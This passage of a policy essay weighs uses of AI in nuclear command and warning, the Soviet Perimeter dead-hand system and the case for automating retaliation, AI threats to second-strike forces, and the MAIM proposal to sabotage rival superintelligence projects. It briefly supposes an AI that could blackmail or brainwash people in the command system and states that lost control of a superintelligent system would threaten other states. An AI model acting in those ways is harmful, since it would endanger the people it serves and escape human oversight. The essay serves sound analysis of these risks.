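| Can something else limit the harm? | Yes, inspections and other missiles | Only before the launch order |

### A worn part and a false attack

Suppose maintenance software predicts another year of life for a part in a missile's guidance system, and the part fails after a month. A technician finds the fault at the next routine test. The crew takes the missile out of service for a few days and replaces the part, while other missiles cover its targets. Engineers add the failure to the records, and later predictions improve. If the software instead predicts failure too early, the air force throws away a part that still works.

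More seriously, the software might overestimate the life of the same part in every missile, so that many became unreliable at once. Routine tests on a sample of missiles would probably reveal this within months, but only if the air force kept testing after it began to trust the software. If testing continued, predictive maintenance could be an acceptable use of AI.

Suppose that satellite sensors register sunlight on clouds as rocket plumes, as Soviet ones did in 1983, and a language model reports a probable attack with high confidence. An analyst might notice that the plumes looked odd, or a radar operator might notice that no missiles had appeared. But if the same model also summarised the radar data, the president might learn of the missing tracks only from a qualifying phrase in the summary's third sentence. Someone would have to find the mistake, convince the others on the call and withdraw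 the assessment within the president's few minutes of deliberation, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Even careful software would miss some errors. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, causing a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, since a realistic training tape imitates those data. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have found the error.

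The attack assessment therefore fails, but a more modest tool might not. A classifier could flag a track for an analyst and display the raw signal beside it, while another team assessed the radar data without the software. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, names three things that determine the risk: the role of people, whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The classifier would do better than the attack assessment on the first two, because its failure alone could not produce a confirmed warning.

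Lin says that his criteria have no common scale, and that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Simply counting the criteria met would be too lenient. Software could have commercial equivalents, be easy to switch off and produce output that people could check without time pressure, and still be unacceptable if one unnoticed error could start a war. For the gravest uses, approval should require low stakes or a reliable way to limit the harm.

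### False confidence before the decision

Shanahan, the retired general, writes that the danger of automating launch authority is well understood and that governments can prohibit it fairly easily. He worries more about software that makes leaders too sure of what they know. Such software could be almost anywhere, because the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and a huge number of conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could.

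An invented example illustrates his concern. An image classifier built for conventional targeting reports a fuel truck as a missile transporter. A language model summarises the report for an intelligence office and leaves out the classifier's doubts. A second model, preparing a briefing on enemy intentions, finds both documents and treats them as two independent signs that missiles are moving. Each program has made a small error, and none is part of nuclear command. The officers who brief the president may not know that AI was involved.

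An AI system's distance from the launch order is an incomplete measure of its risk. CSIS's *Left of Launch* describes four priority areas for AI, including intelligence and warning, as far from any launch decision. That is correct as a matter of procedure, but a mistaken belief formed in intelligence and warning can still reach the president.

Shanahan is also wary of AI agents, because he expects that enforcing limits on what they do will be far harder than giving them a task. He wants governments to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options, and to study how AI in every connected system could influence a nuclear decision. He says no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis, so these studies could not be conclusive.

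He still sees clear value in AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific work, and he doesn't want to halt adoption. But he accepts that thorough evaluation might justify outright bans in some cases, and he thinks the risks of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits. This puts him much closer than McGuire to those who want AI kept out.

### Disagreements about which uses are safe

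Hruby and Miller compared uses of AI by benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability, meaning how far each would discourage a first strike or an arms race. They rated reliable communication best, including cyber defence and rerouting messages. They judged automated retaliation the most dangerous use in nuclear command, and also favoured banning fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems. They saw real benefits in early warning and decision support but wanted governments to examine the risks closely.

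They thought using AI for early warning with today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilising if governments managed the risks. The case is less clear with new sensors. A network that tracks hypersonic missiles also helps to intercept them, which Russia would see as a threat to its deterrent. A network that finds mobile launchers would alarm China and North Korea, which rely on them, and might push states with small arsenals towards launch on warning.

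Hruby and Miller called decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, whereas participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable thought it could present extreme risks. They may have meant different things by the term. Hruby and Miller wrote before ChatGPT and had in mind tools that merge battlefield data or calculate the consequences of an option. The roundtable's category included software that advises the president. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from CNA, a research organisation near Washington, lists ways either kind could go wrong even with accurate output, such as unskilled use and the loss of operators' own skills.

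CNAS makes eight recommendations to American policymakers. One addresses this confusion by asking for policy and technical criteria that specify exactly how and when to keep people in the loop in every nuclear-related process. CNAS also recommends including AI in reviews of the arsenal and investing in AI-enabled cyber and space defences. The rest concern expertise, norms, diplomacy, consultation with allies, and crisis management with China and Russia.

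### Whether an assistant shares in the decision

Advocates of exclusion object that software that selects the facts makes part of the decision, and Lin comes close to conceding this in imagining a chain from satellite to president. Defenders of AI in support roles can reply that presidents have always depended on staff who choose what to show them. But a president can ask a general for his reasons and another officer for a second opinion, and two officers are less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of a program.

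Designers could make the software easier to challenge, for instance by displaying the raw data and requiring a separate human assessment. But saving time was the main reason for installing the software, and these safeguards take time, so a government has to give up some of the speed it gained if it wants more checking.

Rapid progress in AI would increase the pressure to rely on it. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk conversation, said he would now choose a driverless taxi over an average human driver every time. He found it hard to imagine that, within five or ten years, AI agents wouldn't do much of the work of intelligence and targeting better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old. Vaddi thought he was probably right, but replied that the final choice would still be political. The president would still decide, but would have few grounds for rejecting advice from a system with a better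 record than any adviser.

Lin's criteria would still partly hold as AI improves, because they mostly concern the task rather than the software's ability. A more capable model doesn't give a president more time to check its work or make a launched missile recallable. A government that applied the criteria strictly would refuse an AI-written attack assessment even from an excellent model, and would have to accept that it might be rejecting the more accurate source.

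### Too few crises to learn from

A government would struggle to settle the matter by testing because there is little to test against. Marion Messmer, writing for Chatham House, points out that hardly any data on nuclear crises exist, and that each crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. A system trained on other crises might misread the signals. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an article from AI Frontiers, adds that there are no data on fighting a nuclear war and AI has a poor record of resisting opponents who manipulate its inputs.

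The shortage of training data is worse for some tasks than for others. Missile tests have produced real recordings of rocket plumes, and engineers can use physics to simulate missiles they have seldom observed, so software that recognises plumes has data to learn from. There is almost no such data for judging whether an enemy means to attack, and even after a crisis historians may disagree about what each side intended. For this reason, Lin considers using AI to judge intent inherently risky.

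A good record in real crises would prove little about a system's reliability. If a system came through ten crises without a mistake, its chance of failing in the next one could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even assuming that crises are all alike and independent of one another. Getting that figure below 1 per cent would take about 300 crises without a mistake. Simulations could supply that many, but they would test the system against the simulation designers' idea of a crisis.

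Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that proper procedures for testing AI in early warning did not yet exist. Participants in the 2026 roundtable found that testing still lagged behind the development of new uses. They partly blamed a lack of shared knowledge, since policymakers often don't understand the models and AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing all AI has drawbacks too. Hruby and Miller noted that the American system is more than 30 years old, consists of more than 200 separate systems, and was designed for a massive Russian attack. It now has to deal with hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and conflicts in which conventional and nuclear forces share satellites. New sensors may produce more data than people can process in time. NTI (2025) concluded that modernisation should put innovation ahead of replacing Cold War systems with similar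 ones.

This argument is strongest for cyber defence. Attackers will use AI whatever the defenders decide, and a person reading network logs may be too slow to stop an automated intrusion. The argument is weaker for AI in general, because new radars, faster links and conventional software would fix some of the problems with old equipment. The Federation of American Scientists recommended in 2025 that the government compare every proposed use of AI with simpler upgrades and changes of doctrine before adopting it.

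After the 2026 roundtable, the organisation suggested giving priority to AI for maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verification and finding weaknesses in computer security, while preventing these tools from spreading into more sensitive work. This would bring many of the benefits with the least risk. It would not give the president the extra minutes, which depend on using AI in the warning system, where good test data are scarcest and an error would be hardest to correct in time.

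## The case for automating nuclear retaliation

A government that fears a surprise attack could arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders, instead of trying to give them a few more minutes to decide. Very few specialists recommend this. The best-known exceptions are Lowther and McGiffin, who both worked on deterrence at American military or research institutes and made the case in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). The argument starts from the risk of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their links to the forces before they can give an order. After such an attack, a country could have hundreds of missiles left and nobody able to fire them. An enemy who expected this might be tempted to strike first, and would have less reason to do so if retaliation were automatic.

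A separate argument is that automation makes the threat of retaliation more credible. Once missiles have destroyed a country's cities, retaliation saves nobody there and may bring more missiles. An enemy might therefore gamble that a surviving leader would hold back. A threat that would harm the country making it is more credible if that country cannot withdraw it. Strategists illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing retaliation over to a computer could similarly remove a president's option to hold back. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

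The two arguments require different machines. A machine that protects against decapitation only has to act when the leaders are dead or out of contact, while one that makes a threat irrevocable has to act even if a living leader has changed his mind.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the only country known to have built anything like this. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its Perimeter system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyist wiki page and a weak source, adds that if the link still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down.

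In the last stage, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, command missiles would fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving intercontinental missiles, which could then take off even if their crews were dead. Blair (1993) wrote that the Soviets exercised the system on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test.

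Accounts differ on how much of the launch decision was left to people. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were killed or neutralised. Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, also describes a fully automatic launch. But according to a magazine account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the last step fell to whoever was on duty in the bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Beudot writes that three officers were stationed there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the system had safeguards and was less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

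David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the Soviets had considered and rejected a totally automatic system called Dead Hand. Many writers now use that name for Perimeter, which may explain the confusion. If Hoffman is right, Perimeter is a precedent for handing over authority automatically, but a person would still have had to launch the missiles. That person would probably have known little beyond what the machine had inferred.

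Hoffman also gives the best reason for building such a system. He thinks Perimeter was meant to relieve ageing leaders of the pressure to respond at once to a warning. A leader who had switched it on could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Hoffman put the leader's reasoning this way: "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." On this account, automating retaliation could make launch on warning less necessary and so reduce the danger from false alarms.

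The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which makes more sense if they meant it to reassure their own leaders than if they meant it to deter an enemy, who would have to know about it. Lowther and McGiffin write that once the United States knew of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If Perimeter prompted that signal, it did eventually have some effect on the United States.

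The system's current condition is uncertain. Andersen reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved. But both men had an interest in convincing other countries that the system worked.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons will leave a president too little time to respond. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

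They say this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That is also its main weakness, since the American system could respond to a warning alone and a false alarm might set it off. Perimeter required explosions and a lost communications link with the leadership before it would act. A machine that waited for explosions could still retaliate after a strike that killed the leadership, without running the risk of responding to a false alarm.

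The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin list three alternatives:

- building forces that could survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways
- striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent
- placing missiles near adversaries, so that they too have little time and agree to negotiate

They say that choosing among these options is not their main concern. They also concede that AI could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as a program learned Go, and that a more limited system would relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree".

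O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied a month later that the United States should not build a dead hand. Andersen accepts that the time for a decision is shrinking, but points out that American submarines would most likely survive a first strike. In the ChinaTalk conversation, McGuire said that Russia had automated because it did not trust its people to use the weapons and had a less professional military. He thought the United States would gain much less, because it trains its crews extensively and has planned for a strike that kills its leaders. Even so, an American president who doubted that an order would get through might also be tempted to automate.

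Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has seen players respond in this way. Andersen describes a game that Schneider devised in 2018. People including former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played it 115 times. In the game, an enemy considering a nuclear strike on the United States has a cyberweapon that may cut the president's link to the nuclear forces. Some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely. Andersen gives no count, and the players seldom specified how the automation would work or whether anyone could install it in time. Their impulses under stress are weak evidence of what a government would do after months of study.

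Their fear had some basis. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, cites war-game experiments by Schneider and two colleagues in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an enemy's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

### Testing automated threats

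Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more credible. They asked people in Britain to imagine that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

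They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. The last two surveys dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. Each member of the public read one of the two threats, while each MP read both in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from those to the other threat.

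| Measure | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

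The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they thought it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The sample is small, so nine percentage points correspond to about ten MPs.

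*Out of the Loop Again* compares explicit threats with a vaguer warning, in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. Relative to that warning, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the MPs' reluctance to defy him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and an automated one raised it by 0.56. Putin would therefore get about 70 per cent of the effect from an explicit threat without automation.

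*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, calls the effects meaningful but modest and advises NATO countries not to automate. It also discusses bluffing. A government could claim to have such a machine without building one, since it would hardly show an enemy the source code. The people surveyed were told that the system was switched on. In a real crisis they would have had to guess whether it was, and the effect would probably be smaller, though Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a moderate chance that the claim was true might make a government hesitate.

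The surveys are weak evidence for a defensive dead hand, because in them Putin was alive and using the machine to protect a conquest. If automation does make threats more credible, aggressors would benefit too.

### Deterrence against accidents

Even a machine that deters attacks may fire by mistake. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate attack without automation, *b* the chance with it, and *e* the yearly chance of accidental launch that automation adds. If *H* is the harm from a deliberate attack and *K* the harm from an accidental launch, automation pays only if

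(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *e* × *K*

The table applies this to two imaginary countries, using invented numbers. It treats the two harms as equal, so automation is worthwhile only if *e* is smaller than the fall in the chance of attack.

| Country | Chance of attack without automation (*a*) | Chance with it (*b*) | Added accident risk at which it breaks even (*e*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large power with submarines at sea | 10 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
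| Small power that fears decapitation | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The small power can accept an accident risk 100 times as high as the large power can, because it has far more to gain from automating retaliation. The large power already deters most attacks with its submarines, so even a very reliable machine could leave it worse off.

Suppose each country switches its machine on only in a crisis, and has one crisis every ten years. The large power would break even at one accidental launch in 1,000 crises, and the small power at one in ten. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that its machine met this standard, the large power would need about 3,000 crises without an accidental launch, and the small power about 29. At one crisis a decade, neither country could collect that record from real events.

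The calculation so far leaves out the deaths that certain retaliation would add if deterrence failed. Suppose retaliation raised the harm of a deliberate attack from 100 units to 150, while an accidental launch still caused 100. The small power's expected yearly loss from attack would then fall from 2 units to 1.5, and automation would break even at an added accident risk of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100. A government that ignored the deaths it caused abroad could judge automation worthwhile even if it made the world less safe.

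Hoffman's account of Perimeter suggests the opposite. If the machine allowed leaders to stop launching on warning, it might prevent more accidents than it caused. The added risk *e* would then be negative, and automation would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody. This is the strongest version of the case, but it depends on leaders actually waiting. A country could get the same benefit without a machine by making its forces and command links hard to destroy. That is expensive, and a poor country might find the machine cheaper.

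### What faster AI progress would change

Rapid progress in AI could strengthen the motive to automate retaliation, especially for weaker states. If AI helps an enemy find hidden missiles or win a conventional war quickly, a government has more reason to fear losing its forces or leaders before it can respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to use AI dangerously the more confident they are in their second strike. Schwartz and Horowitz add that recent advances make a state's claim to have automated launch more technically believable, even when the state is bluffing.

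Progress could also raise the risk of accidents. Perimeter reportedly followed a few fixed rules, which engineers could inspect. A learning system that judged whether an attack was under way would be much harder to verify. Andersen recalls an experiment in which tiny changes to animal pictures caused a neural network to mistake a panda for a gibbon. An enemy might try to fool a warning sensor in a similar way. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not fully protect it, since the Stuxnet cyberattack reached an Iranian nuclear facility that was also disconnected.

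The danger would grow if several countries automated nuclear retaliation. Andersen cites Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, who warned that this could lead to a "flash war". Such a war would resemble Chaudhry and Klein's artificial escalation, except that no leader would approve the launches. The risk of an accident with one country's system would then depend partly on other countries' systems, which it had never seen.

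A government could avoid some of this by using fixed rules, as the Soviets did. A dead hand system triggered by explosions and a broken communications link needs no machine learning. But attackers' AI could keep improving while the rules stayed the same, and it might find a way to imitate the signals that trigger a launch. The states with the strongest reason to automate would probably also have the least money and expertise to test for such weaknesses.

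## The case that AI outside nuclear command is the larger danger

The positions described so far all concern what software should do inside nuclear command. Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, thinks this is the wrong problem. In a 2026 AI Frontiers article, he argues that governments will not let AI make launch decisions, but that AI used elsewhere is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. He calls measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic".

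### Why governments might never delegate a launch

Singer's main reason is political. Leaders trust their own judgement, and he thinks that leaders who wouldn't let AI choose a Supreme Court justice will certainly not let it decide on nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed letting AI decide would face a public outcry. Authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power, and China's rules give launch authority to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

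He also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks and used AI to track what was moving and what to hit. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen. Singer cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But these were published requests, which would not have included a secret project.

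The argument is convincing when a leader is alive and in contact with the forces, but weaker when the leaders may be dead, which is the situation the Soviets built Perimeter to handle. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Singer also relies on American law and the 2024 agreement between the United States and China, but Kimball points out that governments have no agreed definition of a human in the loop and no way to enforce one.

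Singer says little about AI in early warning, where exclusionists and their opponents disagree most. A president who refuses to delegate anything can still act on a false warning.

### Arms racing, miscalculation and speed

Singer describes three ways AI could lead people into a nuclear war. One is an arms race in which coming second seems intolerable. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, yet the German navy remained a threat throughout the First World War. China has about 600 warheads to the United States' 3,700 and still deters it. Singer thinks leaders would not accept being that far behind in AI, because they fear that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead permanently. They would therefore see every advance by a rival as a potential catastrophe.

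Another danger is miscalculation. Analysts can count ships and missiles, yet in the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers, and later more missiles, than the United States. AI is harder to measure, and each side will hide what its systems can do, so the systems will probably first meet in a real crisis. Singer adds that fake images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He also sees a parallel with 1914, when the belief that new technology favoured the attacker helped drive the rush to war.

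The third is speed. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-enabled navigation and control to steer around sensors and defences, and Singer says they cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather see governments regulate these weapons than worry about AI launching a strike. But much of the danger comes from their flight path, and they would still shorten the warning time if they used ordinary guidance software.

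Singer supports these mechanisms mostly with historical analogies and doesn't estimate how much risk AI adds, so his ranking of the dangers is a judgement. The mechanisms would matter most if they made a government doubt that its nuclear forces could survive an attack. A RAND nuclear specialist quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) warned that people who expected to lose if they hesitated might develop "itchier trigger fingers", and that AI could therefore make war more likely even with humans still in control.

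### How AI might weaken a second strike

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this danger on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They described three ways to take away a rival's second strike: destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the links that carry its launch orders, and shooting down whatever it fires.

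Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI might combine faint clues from sources such as sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could add data. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and the defender can mislead the software by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy said a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack.

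Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at recognising vehicles in images. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need an exact position. If AI narrowed that area, the attacker would need fewer warheads. The defender could respond cheaply by putting netting over roads, building decoys and moving the trucks at night or under cloud.

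Cyberattacks on command links are the most uncertain part of this argument. Winter-Levy thought they might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find and destroy more weapons. But the attacker could not test its malicious software on the real network without risking discovery, and a defender that found it might think a nuclear attack was starting. Even cutting the links might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

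Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but an adversary can disguise its missile tests so that the software is trained on misleading data. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors.

### Why a perfect first strike is unlikely

An attacker would need near-perfect reliability to destroy all of a country's submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose the country has 10 submarines and 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 110 is only about 33 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent for each, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough might expose every launcher, or one good decoy might protect many. The attacker would have to guess which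 was more likely without having tried the operation.

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a broader case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), meant to cover everything from today's language models to superintelligence. He argues that a state could counter an enemy's AI without having AI as good. If AI could break into command networks, a state could physically disconnect them from other networks. If AI made missile defence perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and even a superintelligence couldn't predict the result because it would lack the necessary information.

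Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the command system, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems. Some of his remedies are also alarming. If nuclear powers hid bombs in each other's cities, this might preserve deterrence, but it would create many new opportunities for accidents and theft.

Govind Pimpale is less confident that deterrence would survive. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 article for AI Frontiers, he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by 90 per cent. The leading country could then build defences and sensors faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he notes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with an accuracy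 of 55 per cent, so it could expect to stop at most about 24 warheads. He thinks a much cheaper system could include thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. He adds that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could catch them without a difficult search.

Much depends on whether the attacker's technology changes faster than the defender's forces. Winter-Levy called the periods when the attacker is ahead windows of vulnerability. He cited the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. An intelligence explosion could open such a window much more suddenly. Rivals would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and could respond. A large improvement in how the other side analyses images it already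 collects is more worrying, because rivals might not notice it.

A window might be dangerous even if an attack would leave some weapons intact. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of China's 600 warheads and missile defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest. Twelve would still get through. Many academic theorists think the prospect of this would deter an attacker almost as well as the full arsenal. Others, whose approach has long been American policy, think that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that threatening an enemy's forces is worthwhile because it could limit the damage. A government that takes this view might use AI to target an enemy's weapons even if it didn't expect to find them all.

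Threatened states would respond before they knew how well AI could find their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy expects them to build more warheads, move their launchers faster and perhaps give junior officers authority to fire. Each step would help protect their ability to retaliate but make an accident more likely. AI could also help them hide their forces, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed or making underwater drones sound like submarines. The Modern War Institute notes that the resulting uncertainty could discourage a first strike, since the attacker could never be sure of its targets, but could also encourage an arms race and more aggressive spying.

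### Stopping missiles before launch

Left-of-launch operations aim to stop missiles before they leave the ground, and can include sabotaging their electronics, disrupting launch orders and bombing the launchers. An AI prediction that an enemy is about to fire could be wrong, because an order to fire might be the only thing that distinguishes an attack from an exercise or a precaution.

Suppose software estimates on each day of a long confrontation whether the enemy is about to attack, and the enemy is about to attack on one day in 1,000. The software detects 99 per cent of real preparations and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. Over 1,000 days it will give about ten false alarms and one true one, so only about one alarm in eleven will be right. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the event is rare. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since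 software that never predicted an attack would be right on 999 days out of 1,000.

The prediction could also help cause the attack. A government that feared for its mobile launchers would send them out of their garrisons. The other side's software might classify this as preparation for a launch. If the other side then prepared to strike the launchers, the first government would have a real reason to fire them before it lost them. All of this could happen with both presidents making every decision themselves and no AI in either country's nuclear command.

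### War to stop a rival's superintelligence

A government might also start a war to stop a rival from developing more powerful AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AI that matches the best human experts in every field. If leaders believe that the winner could dominate everyone else, they have a reason to attack before the rival finishes. The danger is greater if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate others.

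There are partial precedents for a preventive attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got nuclear weapons. These cases show that a preventive attack can seem reasonable to serious people, but also that governments have held back when the stakes were very high.

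Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors, two technology executives, want to turn this fear into a form of deterrence. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and no state that knew this would try to gain a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. They propose a series of increasingly severe actions that rivals could take.

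| Step | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and spying on their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

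They argue that the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies, hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it.

The main objection is that sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a forecast about someone else's research. American officials learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles caught on aircraft filters, but the Modern War Institute doubts that anything comparable would reveal the first superintelligence. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never going to succeed.

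The victim might also misunderstand the purpose of the attack. Suppose hackers cut the power to a data centre and the failure spreads to a base that handles missile warnings. Officers there would see part of their network fail without knowing that the target was an AI company. If the victim believed that the attacker would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces, it would have even more reason to expect the worst. The ladder has no nuclear step, but its last step, broader hostilities between nuclear powers, has no clear upper limit.

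Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each side make its escalation ladder known in advance, build data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They also propose inspections to help states distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial services. A later defence of the scheme, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argues that the danger of conflict comes from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the scheme for the whole danger, but openly preparing for sabotage could still make governments more willing to carry it out.

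Fearon's argument implies that if nuclear retaliation remained possible whatever AI a rival built, a country that fell behind could still deter an invasion and would have much less reason to attack a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a long lead might be hard to keep, because AI companies cannot yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models. However, Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Secure nuclear forces would therefore remove the motive for preventive war only if leaders trusted them to stay secure.

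### Several dangers at once

Supporters of exclusion can accept all of this and still want AI kept out of nuclear command, because removing one danger is worthwhile even if it is not the largest. For example, if a false warning from a classifier could start a war, the existence of hypersonic missiles is no reason to install the classifier.

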